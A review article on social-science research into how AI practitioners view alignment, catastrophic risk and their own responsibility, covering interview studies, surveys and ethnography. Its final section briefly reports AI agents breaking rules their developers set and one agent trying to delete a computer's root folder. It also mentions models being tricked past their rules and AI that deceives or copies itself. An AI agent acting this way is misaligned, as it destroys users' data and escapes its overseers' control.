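# How AI practitioners understand alignment and catastrophic risk: what interviews and fieldwork have found

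## Who has been studied, and what interviews and fieldwork can show

Artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners are people who build, study or test AI systems, or work to make them safe, in companies, universities and non-profit organisations. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Some think it could one day kill a great many people or escape human control. Others think such talk distracts from existing harms, and some leave the question to other people. Since about 2019, social scientists, computer scientists and a few journalists have tried to find out what practitioners believe and how they see their own role, mostly through long interviews and occasionally by working beside them. The studies are small, several of them based on fifteen to twenty-five interviews, and they answer some questions well but leave others almost unanswered.

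### Alignment, catastrophe and AGI

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This can fail because a modern system learns its behaviour from data and feedback, and what it learns may differ from what its developers wanted. Definitions vary. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as making systems behave in accordance with human intentions, while Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* refers to human values instead. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) uses the word for the danger that a machine might develop goals that do not reflect human values and be able to pursue them despite human efforts to stop it. Many practitioners use it more narrowly, for the training that makes a chatbot polite and helpful, so two people who say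 they work on alignment may do very different work.

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of society. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential, and people in interviews do not always distinguish the two. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is used even more loosely. It usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but a survey of experts that Nathan and Hyams cite defined it as AI that can accomplish any task more effectively than humans, so two people who give different dates for AGI may have different events in mind.

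The word "safety" causes the same trouble. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that governs how they apply the word. Many safety researchers, if asked, would probably agree that AI safety covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. In practice, they often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. An interviewer who relies on the stated definition will misread the rest of the transcript.

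One remedy is to supply the definitions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave every participant the same definition of a technical term when it first came up. This makes the answers easier to compare, but the answers are then about the interviewers' concept, which may not be the one a participant uses at work.

### Three overlapping groups

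Most of the research covers machine learning researchers and engineers, who build systems that learn from data, in universities and in companies of every size. A smaller body of work covers staff of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models. Field and colleagues restrict that term to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The remaining group is safety researchers, who work to find and reduce the dangers of AI systems.

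The groups studied overlap. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, seven worked at a frontier lab, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Former lab scientists still have lab experience when they move to another group. Safety researchers are even harder to classify, since many of them work at frontier labs. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe them as part of an "epistemic community", a network that shares moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge, with members across the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

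The same person can come close to fitting several of the categories. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls weighing a job at Anthropic against a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team, where he would have done conceptual research with a friend. A study that sorted people by employer would have classified him under whichever company he joined, while one that sorted them by subject might have called him a safety researcher in both cases.

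Ethics workers, who are responsible for fairness, accountability or responsible use, are usually separate from safety teams. Bo and colleagues call safety and ethics the two dominant camps of the wider field, and they tried to sample both. They surveyed 93 people: 32 in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research (how systems and society affect each other), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy. About 71% worked in academia. Of the 17 people they then interviewed, 14 were academics and only one worked in industry, so the interviews are limited evidence about life inside companies.

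### From conversation to finding

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but may follow up on whatever the person says. Nathan and Hyams held fifteen, each lasting thirty to eighty minutes, about half with people in AI and half with people in biotechnology. Their guide covered the person's background, their view of the risks, how well those risks are governed, what might improve governance, and who should act. Field and colleagues often followed a prediction by asking what evidence would change the person's mind. The main reason to accept small samples is that interviews allow this kind of follow-up, which questionnaires with fixed answers do not. Interviews are good at bringing out the reasons behind a belief, and they can reveal positions the researcher had not thought to ask about.

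The usual next step is thematic analysis. The researcher reads the transcripts, attaches short labels (codes) to passages, looks for codes that overlap, rereads everything with the revised codes, and groups them into a few recurring themes. For example, several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said, in different words, that a scientist is neutral about how others use a discovery. The two researchers coded this as "scientist neutrality" and later placed it above narrower codes, such as the one for scientists who described themselves as engineers.

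Another reader might make those choices differently, and studies guard against this to varying degrees. In Nathan and Hyams's study, the second author checked and challenged the draft analysis. Bo and colleagues had two further researchers code independently before the whole team settled the themes. In Field and colleagues' study, the first author alone developed the codes, and the team did not calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure of how often separate coders agree. For their charts, they gave anonymised transcripts, one at a time, to Anthropic's model Claude, which sorted each participant's position into categories and could answer "unsure".

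The interviewer also influences the material before anyone codes it. The interviews with AI professionals in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) followed the participants' lead, and the paper acknowledges that the interviewer's views affected the answers. Such evidence also becomes outdated quickly. These interviews date from 2021 and 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds.

Counts in this literature need careful reading. When Field and colleagues report that a worry about concentrated power occurred in six transcripts, they mean that six people raised it. The other nineteen interviewees may have disagreed, not thought of it, or run out of time.

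In an open-ended survey, everyone answers the same written question in their own words, and the researcher codes the replies much as they would code interview transcripts. This method can reach hundreds of people with little effort, and the fixed wording makes the counts easier to compare. But the researcher can't ask a respondent who writes "alignment is overblown" what they take alignment to be, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer at all. Rating scales, which Bo and colleagues used in their survey, give tidier numbers but measure only what the researchers thought to list.

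### Why fifteen out of twenty is not three quarters

Most interview studies in this field use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they know. Many add snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. Nathan and Hyams began with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked them for more names, and then looked for gaps in seniority, research area, geography, gender and policy experience. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Of those 25, seven came from searches of the published literature, eight from conference workshops, and ten through professional networks and recommendations.

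Recruiting interviewees through referrals can overstate how common a view is. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, and 300 of them (30%) think AI could cause a catastrophe. An interviewer knows two of the 300 from a reading group on the subject. Those two suggest friends, who suggest more friends, until the interviewer has 20 people, 15 of whom hold the view. That is 75%, two and a half times the true share. Chance does not explain the gap, because a random sample of 20 would include about six such people on average, and the probability of drawing 15 or more would be below one in 20,000. Another 20 interviews arranged the same way would not help, since they would draw on the same social circles.

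The 15 do show that the view is common in at least one circle, and what reasons people there give for it. That may be most of what someone needs to understand a belief.

Good purposive sampling can even push the share of participants who hold a view further from the true share in the field. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which is a sensible way to hear the full range of arguments but a poor way to measure how many people hold each one. They make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers, and Nathan and Hyams say they did not aim for a representative sample. Only one in seven invited researchers gave an hour to talk about AI automating AI research, and they may well have cared more about the subject than the rest. Comparisons within a sample are somewhat safer, but if lab staff were recruited mostly through friends and academics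 mostly through their publications, some of the difference between the two groups would come from the recruiting.

### What people say and what they do

A better sample would not remove the most serious limit, which is that nearly all of this evidence is what practitioners say about themselves. An engineer might tell an interviewer that she fears misuse of the model she helps to train, and that her team skips a safety check when a deadline is close. The researcher has not seen anyone skip a check, and learns of the gap between the engineer's belief and her practice only because she noticed it and chose to mention it. Interviews miss gaps that people do not notice or that a confidentiality agreement covers. They can also overstate doubt, since a person may voice more of it to a sympathetic stranger than they ever show at work.

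Participants' accounts of what other people think are even weaker evidence. In the study by Field and colleagues, participants generally said their coworkers shared their views. Field and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the views belong to institutions and not only to individuals. That may be right, but people also tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, and an interview can't show which explanation is correct.

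Ethnography gets nearest to practice, because the researcher spends a long period among a group and records what its members do as well as what they say. From 2023 to 2025 the anthropologist Joseph Wilson worked as an intern at a Toronto company that designs chips for running AI models, which he calls NextChipAI. *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (Wilson 2025) describes the days after the first prototypes arrived from the factory in Taiwan, when Wilson asked a junior engineer whether she had helped get anything running on the chip. "Well… not really," she replied, and a software engineer immediately cut in to insist that she had, because nobody could credit the result to a single person. A private interview would have recorded only her answer, but Wilson also saw a colleague correct it, which is evidence that people in that office hold each other to sharing credit.

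Even there, much of the material is what people said. For example, a manager told Wilson about the engineer who sniffed a circuit board to find a fault.

Another ethnographer spent twelve weeks as a member of a team building a tool on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This ethnographer, the first author of *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), took part in the team's meetings and informal discussions. The paper defends this approach on the grounds that such models behave unpredictably and the criteria for judging them shift as the work goes on, so many decisions rest on judgments nobody writes down. A twelve-week study of one team cannot show how common its findings are, and an observer who is also a colleague has a stake in the result.

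### Access to the frontier labs

As of early December 2026, no academic appears to have published an ethnography carried out inside a frontier lab. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research on how companies practise responsible AI, lists the frontier labs as a subject for future study. It calls for more ethnographic and long-running work, and notes that access to frontline practitioners remains a significant constraint. *In the Walled Garden* (Scheuerman, 2024) describes how hard it is for outside researchers to get into technology companies, though such research can reveal workplace habits and organisational limits that outsiders would not otherwise see.

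The nearest academic work studies the people around the labs. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for their ethnography of the AI safety community. Outsiders can reach all of these without a company's permission. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale, has done fieldwork among machine learning researchers and developers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Spencer Marc Kaplan* grant record describes participant observation, interviews and media analysis, at official industry sites and in places outside work. The Foresight Institute's *Spencer Kaplan* profile, which dates from before the summer of 2026, lists the ethnography as still in progress. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification* (2026), an article in *Anthropological Theory*,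 reports "ethnographic engagements" with people who develop generative models, which does not mean its researchers had access to a particular lab.

AI companies have been more willing to share their data with outside researchers than to let them into their offices. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, using a system designed to protect users' privacy. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had published independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Such studies can show what customers do with a model, but not how the staff who trained it think about its dangers.

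The remaining evidence comes from insiders and journalists. Some ethnographers have taken jobs in technology firms and sometimes study their own workplaces, as Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) recounts, but their freedom to publish depends on their employers. Vendrov's memoir covers October 2022 to May 2023 at Anthropic. He wrote it from memory, paraphrases conversations, and says he favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because sharing them did not breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He published it because he thought the public knew too little about how such powerful companies work inside. Journalists have also reported on the labs, sometimes from off-the-record conversations that nobody else can check.

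## The view that risk is someone else's job

Outside researchers rarely get access to frontier labs, so most of what they know about this view comes from the wider profession. Some people who build AI systems believe their job is to find out how something works and then make it work, and that other people should decide how society uses or restricts the result. They don't usually deny that the technology carries risks. One senior AI researcher told Nathan and Hyams that he was "much more interested in building the technology" and would rather live in a world where he never had to think about policy, which he found boring and distressing.

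Others gave gentler reasons. Another senior AI researcher wanted to know what thinking is and did not care much about applications. An experienced epidemiologist considered governance necessary work that some people have a passion and an intuition for, but did not claim to have either. Nathan and Hyams think these answers share the assumption that an interest in governance is a preference a scientist can reasonably lack, though few scientists would say that about checking a calculation for errors.

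### Four themes from fifteen interviews

More than a third of Nathan and Hyams's fifteen interviewees were at the top of their field, and half of the rest were very senior. They worked in companies, universities and civil society, four-fifths in the United States and the others in the European Union. Two-thirds were men. The journal received the paper in January 2021, so the interviews took place well before ChatGPT, and the remarks about how little governance existed describe that period.

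Nathan and Hyams sorted what they heard into four themes: engineering mindset, self-government, pure incentives, and norms and persuasion. The engineering mindset is an interest in understanding and building things that is strong enough to crowd out curiosity about rules and policy. It differs from the "purposive decoupling" that Smith-Doerr and Vardi (2015) described in *Mind the Gap* after observing three groups of chemical scientists in university and industry laboratories. Those scientists kept ethics rules and instruction at a distance, often by joking about them. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees were mostly drawn towards research rather than trying to avoid rules. Research rewards curiosity with regular feedback, while political questions can look irrational or impossible to settle.

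Better ethics courses might reduce the joking, but they would not make policy as absorbing as research. Nathan and Hyams therefore suggest studying what does get scientists interested in risk. Their main example is effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Only a few interviewees mentioned it, however.

Interviewees also described who regulates science in practice. An AI researcher said that self-governance was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening. A biologist said that scientists did not particularly want to govern themselves but could not get anyone else to do it. Several interviewees admired an international consortium of companies that make DNA to order, although it is largely voluntary and covers only about 80% of orders. One scientist who helped set it up had to overcome objections from people who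 argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. Only one interviewee, a scientist at the European Commission, raised the possibility that the people a technology affects might help govern it.

The theme of pure incentives covers explanations based on money and careers. Several interviewees said the strongest problem-solvers choose technical work over policy because it pays best. One described technical experts leaving Washington for California because of the salaries. When pressed on what might make AI safer at this stage, a senior academic who also worked in the private sector hesitated, then proposed regulating big technology companies rather than changing how universities do research. Nathan and Hyams suspect that explaining a research culture by its incentives can be a way of placing responsibility outside the scientific community.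 That seems right, but the incentives may also be real, and fifteen interviews are too few to tell whether people give this explanation because it is accurate or because it is convenient.

Norms and persuasion include the influence of moral argument, fashion and shock. One successful biologist preferred arrangements in which good governance also served the interests of the people it governed. He said he was not trying to convince anybody, but agreed when the interviewer suggested that something must once have convinced him. Interviewees also said that funders prefer exciting work to dull but useful safety research, and that a disaster could change the culture quickly. Several described AI safety as a community separate from AI research. One thought that only a small minority of researchers took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously.

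### The researcher who thinks nobody else cares

Many of the same interviewees had detailed opinions about governance, on topics such as certification for DNA synthesis companies, legal personhood for advanced AI, and audit trails for large data transfers. But they often described themselves as exceptions among uninterested colleagues, a pattern that Nathan and Hyams call exceptionalism. One researcher said that most people working to advance AI capabilities would oppose any governance of their research, and that scientists had "a lot of growing up" to do. A microbiologist who had moved into policy thought that most scientists kept their heads down and had no opinion.

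Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The interviewees may be wrong about their colleagues, and scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another. Or the interviewees may be right, and the study may have mainly reached people who were willing to take a view. A survey could help settle this by asking everyone in a department whether they care about policy and whether they think their colleagues do. If most people cared but guessed that others did not, the interviewees had misjudged their colleagues.

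Possible selection bias is a particular problem for studying this view. Scientists with no interest in governance have little reason to spend an hour discussing it with a political theorist, so the evidence about the least interested scientists comes largely from their frustrated colleagues, who may exaggerate.

### Collingridge misalignment

In 1980 David Collingridge argued that by the time people have developed a technology, it may be too entrenched to reform, so scientists who work on it early have more influence than they might suppose. Nathan and Hyams use the term "Collingridge misalignment" for a mismatch between that influence and an interest in using it. Scientists who could still steer a technology disregard the value of their position, while scientists in neighbouring fields worry about where it is going but have little power over it.

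A researcher who had watched norms develop around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that protein design, the neighbouring field that creates new proteins from scratch, had none. A computer scientist said that people developing AGI knew somebody would have to build institutions and laws to control it, "but they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job."

Nathan and Hyams think the nature of catastrophic risk makes this worse. People find it hard to reason about very unlikely, very harmful events, so they tend to dismiss such risks or leave them to a few obsessives, and the engineering mindset gives them a respectable reason to do so. There were exceptions, including an artificial life researcher who worried directly about misaligned AI. The pattern could also partly reflect who was interviewed. If the people with the most influence over protein design declined interviews or weren't invited,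 the interviews would include only people who work near them.

### What ordinary developers say about responsibility

Studies of less senior practitioners cover harms that are much more ordinary, such as biased predictions and misuse of data, so they are indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. But they show where developers think their responsibility ends.

Tricia Griffin's *AI's moral architects*, from Maastricht University, describes interviews that she and her colleagues did for her doctorate with forty AI developers around the world in 2022. Seventeen of them regarded their occupation as neither ethical nor unethical, mainly because the field was new and few people had examined it. Some called algorithms "just tools" and said the ethics lay in how customers used them. Nathan and Hyams heard a similar view, but Griffin's developers were less indifferent. Only three of the forty said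 they were unaware of ethical debates in their field, and 27 had been unsure at least once in the previous five years about the right thing to do with a data set or a model. Since everyone had volunteered to discuss ethics, the true share of uninterested developers is probably higher.

Griffin's team also asked whether developers could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system, so that someone could investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Asked whether developers should have this authority, sixteen said yes, eighteen said they should only be able to escalate, and one said no. The interviewer did not ask everyone these questions. So about half of those who answered the second question wanted someone else to make the final decision, although nearly all wanted developers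 to be able to escalate a concern.

For *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 developers of predictive health care tools in the United States, out of 76 they contacted. They did not ask directly who was responsible for harm, but participants brought it up while discussing harms and regulation. The researchers identified eight ways developers distanced themselves from possible harms. In four of these, developers played down the risk, for instance by saying that medicine without machine learning was worse or that the problems affected other kinds of AI.

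The other four played down the developer's part in it. Some participants said that the clinician makes the decision, and one compared a model to a cartoon dog that points its body at something worth looking at. Others blamed misuse by customers, said that the question lay outside their role or expertise, or relied on regulation to prevent harm. Nichol and colleagues compare these statements to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for reasoning that lets people act unethically without guilt. They don't claim to have shown that the developers were morally disengaged.

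The researchers found almost no overlap between participants who distanced themselves in these ways and those who accepted some responsibility, but the division may be less clear than that. They quote Participant 26 as an example of distancing, for accepting the company's assurance that federal law would prevent a harm, and also as an example of responsibility, for saying they would probably not work there if patients did not benefit. Few developers in this analysis described doing anything to prevent harm. When the team later reported on forty such interviews in more detail, it found that 70% of participants had made at least one statement showing moral engagement, though most of these showed only awareness of a moral issue.

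To classify a statement as disengaged, a researcher must already think the developer is avoiding a responsibility. But clinicians often do make the final decision, and laws do prevent some harms. A developer who says so may be making an excuse or accurately describing how a hospital works, and the researcher may not be able to tell which from the transcript alone.

Ethnography gives a better idea of why the wider question seldom comes up. *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering* (Wolf and Paine, 2020) reports on fieldwork that began in 2017 at a large technology company, called TechCorp in the paper. It draws on four projects, two of which lasted more than a year. Much of the developers' work was finding out what was going on. A developer called Xavier spent several days on errors in a teammate's code until a colleague asked which version of Keras, a common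 machine learning library, he was using. The newest release had caused the problem. Someone whose week goes like this can easily have no time left for governance, however important they think it is.

Teams at TechCorp also built on models and data that other people had made. One developer noted that word embeddings, which represent words as numbers learned from text, can associate "attorney" with men and "paralegal" with women. A team that uses such a component inherits its bias, so it has to look for problems it didn't create. Each group might assume that another has already checked.

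Yet these engineers did look beyond the code when the product required it. One team studied a client's facilities management in detail because the client refused to change its procedures. A developer building a pharmaceutical marketing tool told clients that the system was faster than people but that nobody would verify every step. These examples suggest that understanding how others will use a system is already part of an engineer's job when a client needs it, though Wolf and Paine were not studying ethics and do not draw this conclusion.

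### Does the division of labour excuse developers?

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that AI developers' limited roles do not relieve them of moral responsibility. Developers are central to the science and business of AI, it says, but the industry gives little weight to their moral judgement. The article draws on Arthur Isak Applbaum's work on adversary roles, which concerns whether a professional role can justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong. It also discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to a result. Each developer can say that their own part was small or that somebody else made the decision, but the article treats these replies as excuses. It adds that interview studies show developers do see themselves as responsible for more than their role. But they lack a community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace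 that would let them act on their judgement. The article concludes that the present arrangement is morally unjustifiable.

This is a criticism of companies and the public at least as much as of developers. Griffin similarly told Maastricht University that companies benefit from treating developers as replaceable "code monkeys" who do not ask awkward questions. Her example is the Dutch child benefit scandal. Someone set the algorithm's parameters so that it rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud, yet the public debate left out the developers. *The practices and politics of machine learning* (2025) identifies feature extraction, in which developers turn raw data into the properties a model will use, as one point where technical work becomes a political choice. If that is right, developers cannot avoid political choices by sticking to technical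 work.

Griffin agrees, however, that legal responsibility should rest with the companies that deploy a system, or with their chief executives. She asks only that developers account for the choices they make. She does not base this demand on the prospect of catastrophe, since she regards talk of imminent AGI as largely hype.

The best defence of this view is that specialisation makes modern research possible, and that people who are good at building models may be bad at deciding what society should do with them. Griffin herself describes a developer who tried to balance fairness against safety without understanding the implications of the trade-off. An engineer who settles such a question alone exercises power over strangers without their mandate. One of Nathan and Hyams's AI experts had a related worry about leaving "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop." By this argument, a conscientious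 engineer should do the technical work well, pass on what they know, and leave the decision to publicly accountable institutions. The argument is stronger still for catastrophic risk, because no individual developer can assess it with much confidence and any effective response would probably need governments.

This is a good argument against letting developers decide alone. It is a much weaker argument for developers taking no interest, because officials depend on people close to the work to tell them what might go wrong. Reporting a concern inside a company can hurt the person who does it, which is a reason for a developer to stay quiet but not for thinking that the concern belongs to someone else. A division of labour also excuses a person only if somebody is doing the other part. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees were describing fields in which they thought almost nobody was doing it at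 the time. One said that self-government was the only option, because the expertise needed to understand the policy questions lay with the people doing the research.

The same problem appears in medicine, where oversight is far better established. When Nichol and colleagues wrote, US regulators had proposed giving developers more responsibility for limiting harm from machine learning, while some developers were relying on regulation to limit it. Patients could then be harmed because each side expected the other to protect them.

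Developers may not need to become policy experts to avoid this. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports an exercise in which developers worked on hypothetical health-care systems while imagining themselves as people the design would affect. The findings suggest that this encouraged them to notice possible consequences for others. Hypothetical exercises cannot establish whether the same developers would later design a real system differently, but under the argument from specialisation, developers mainly need to notice problems and pass them on.

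## The view that present harms and product failures come first

Many practitioners who think about risk worry about who uses AI, how companies deploy it and whether it works, as they would with any other technology. One researcher, answering a University College London (UCL) survey in 2024, dismissed the idea of a superintelligent machine going rogue and worried instead about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". People who take this view may still think a catastrophe is possible, but they think fraud, bias, lost jobs and unreliable products deserve attention first because these harms are already happening.

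### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the UCL survey, is the largest source on how common such worries are. No list of the world's AI researchers existed, so the team built one from 43,325 papers, with 165,226 authors, posted in four AI-related sections of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 the team emailed a random 99,516 of these authors, then sent two reminders and offered no payment. Recipients started 7,595 surveys and completed 5,318. The analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, while the published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started.

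The survey covered people working in 92 countries, and a quarter of the respondents worked in the United States. Because 77% worked in universities or research organisations, the survey is much better evidence about academics than about company staff. About 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

One open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 replies. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, which did not help, and then coded the replies by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined into a final scheme of 51. Each reply could have up to three codes, so the categories' shares overlap. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer as the primary coder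 and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

| Main worry | Share of replies | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm, by criminals for example |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
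| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Performance | 4.0% | Invented answers and other limits in accuracy |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values or control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No concern |

The largest group of worries concerned how people use a model after it leaves the laboratory. Nearly a quarter of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues note that these respondents saw the technology and its makers as neutral and its uses as the problem, much like the developers who told Griffin that algorithms were "just tools". Yet two-thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should bear responsibility for their real-world impacts, so worrying about users did not generally mean excusing developers.

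About 126 people named existential risk and about 149 named alignment or control. Superintelligent or sentient systems came up in 2.0% of replies, and people losing agency or meaning to automation in 1.0%. Together the four groups make up at most 10.4% of replies, and less if any reply carried more than one of these codes. These replies should not all be read as fears of catastrophe. The team's sample reply for alignment and control comes from someone worried about high-stakes decisions that rely on AI without any assurance that it serves our interests, which could describe a hospital or a court today.

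About half of the respondents thought AGI inevitable, though the survey did not define it. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Company staff were more likely than university researchers to name hype, at 7% compared with 4%. There was little sign that company staff were more afraid of extinction, since Karanam reports that the 3% figure was much the same for both.

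### What a top worry leaves out

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how many think a catastrophe is possible, because respondents were asked to name only one thing.

Another question in the same survey let people tick as many possible harms as they liked from a list. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Misinformation was the main worry in only 8.8% of the open replies, so researchers may expect a harm without naming it as their main worry. This also applies to extinction. Someone who is nearly certain that fake videos will distort elections, and who gives a catastrophe a one in twenty chance, could reasonably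 name either as their main worry.

Experts can differ widely on their top concerns and still rate many risks as serious. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. When the 272 participants each picked their top three concerns from 24 risks, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. But the experts who rated each risk gave 18 of the 24, on average, at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. These included false information, a typical present-day concern, at 12.8%.

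More than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses counted as catastrophic, so the bar was far below extinction. These percentages are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards. Still, they undermine the assumption that anyone worried about misinformation must have small harms in mind.

The UCL categories have a similar problem. Malicious use would include both an engineer who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and one who fears phishing emails. Karanam observes that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. Some of the 10.6% may well have been thinking of mass death, but the replies do not show how many.

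Asking researchers directly about extinction gives a different impression. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People already worried about AI are therefore unlikely to account for the result, though respondents who have hardly considered the question may have little basis for an estimate of 5%.

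Each survey has been criticized. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before extinction came up. She adds that 15% of the people she invited took part, compared with 4% for UCL, and that the UCL team does not appear to report trying to measure how non-respondents differed.

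Both surveys can be right. Perhaps half of AI researchers give extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance, and perhaps only one in thirty would name it first. The UCL result mainly reflects what researchers want to talk about when nobody prompts them.

### What "AI safety" means to a product developer

Most people who put AI into products start with a large model that another company or group has trained, adapt it with their own data and build software around it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 18 such developers for about an hour each and analysed 16 of the interviews. Thirteen of the 18 came through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and five through the researchers' own contacts.

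The interviewers first asked participants what "AI safety" meant to them. One developer took it to mean answers that do not offend or break local laws. Another listed users tricking the model into breaking its rules, data theft, serious bugs in code copied from a chatbot, racist output and invented facts. A third mentioned privacy and whether the documents supplied to the model support its answers. Each developer interpreted the general phrase as failures that somebody on the team could look for.

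One participant, P17, works for a company that makes speech recognition software for children in several rural areas. A model trained mostly on city speech will misunderstand these children more often, and the overall error rate may not show this if rural recordings are a small part of the test. In an invented example, a test has 900 recordings of city children, with errors in 5%, and 100 of rural children, with errors in 40%. The overall error rate is 8.5%, which might look acceptable to a manager who sees only the average. P17's team worked with local organisations to collect recordings of a wider range of accents and trained the model further on them. If this cut the rural error rate in the example to 10%, the overall rate would fall only to 5.5%, but the product would become usable for the children it was meant for.

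Other participants described similar repairs, though the researchers did not observe them. P7, who worked on a banking application, masked customers' details before training, and P13 rewrote a chatbot's instructions to keep it polite.

When participants raised broader topics such as carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures. This probably doesn't explain the definitions of "AI safety", which came at the start of the interviews, but the study can't show how many participants also had larger fears.

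Gao and colleagues then surveyed 86 practitioners, asking them to rate only concerns that had come up in the interviews. Average importance ranged from 4.21 to 4.56 on a five-point scale, so the ratings reveal little about priorities. Irresponsible or unintended use by customers scored lowest. Yet the researchers found this kind of use in 30.9% of the 874 cases they examined in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Only failures of reliability (50.3%) and harmful, biased or inappropriate output (32.4%) were more common. Developers may be underrating the problems that arise when other people use their software, even by the standards of a view that puts present harms first.

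### Dangers that have not happened yet

A record of past incidents contains only dangers that have already caused harm. One of Gao's participants, P11, admitted to dealing with "basically the problems that I see", not unexpected ones. If more capable systems bring new kinds of danger, developers who learn from bug reports and news stories will find out late. The UCL replies have the same weakness, since they date from the summer of 2024 and AI systems have become much more capable since then. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about AI that can deceive people or spread copies of itself, and a system might cause no harm of this kind until it can do these things well. Participants raised the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it in 17 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

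AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out several steps with little supervision, provide a partial test of this view. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team building agents for users, and found that the technology had brought new worries. Nineteen worried about accuracy, partly because mistakes add up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Eight said an agent might break the rules its developers had set. As one of them put it, "the constraints are not really constraints." IBM's security staff had flagged another developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine.

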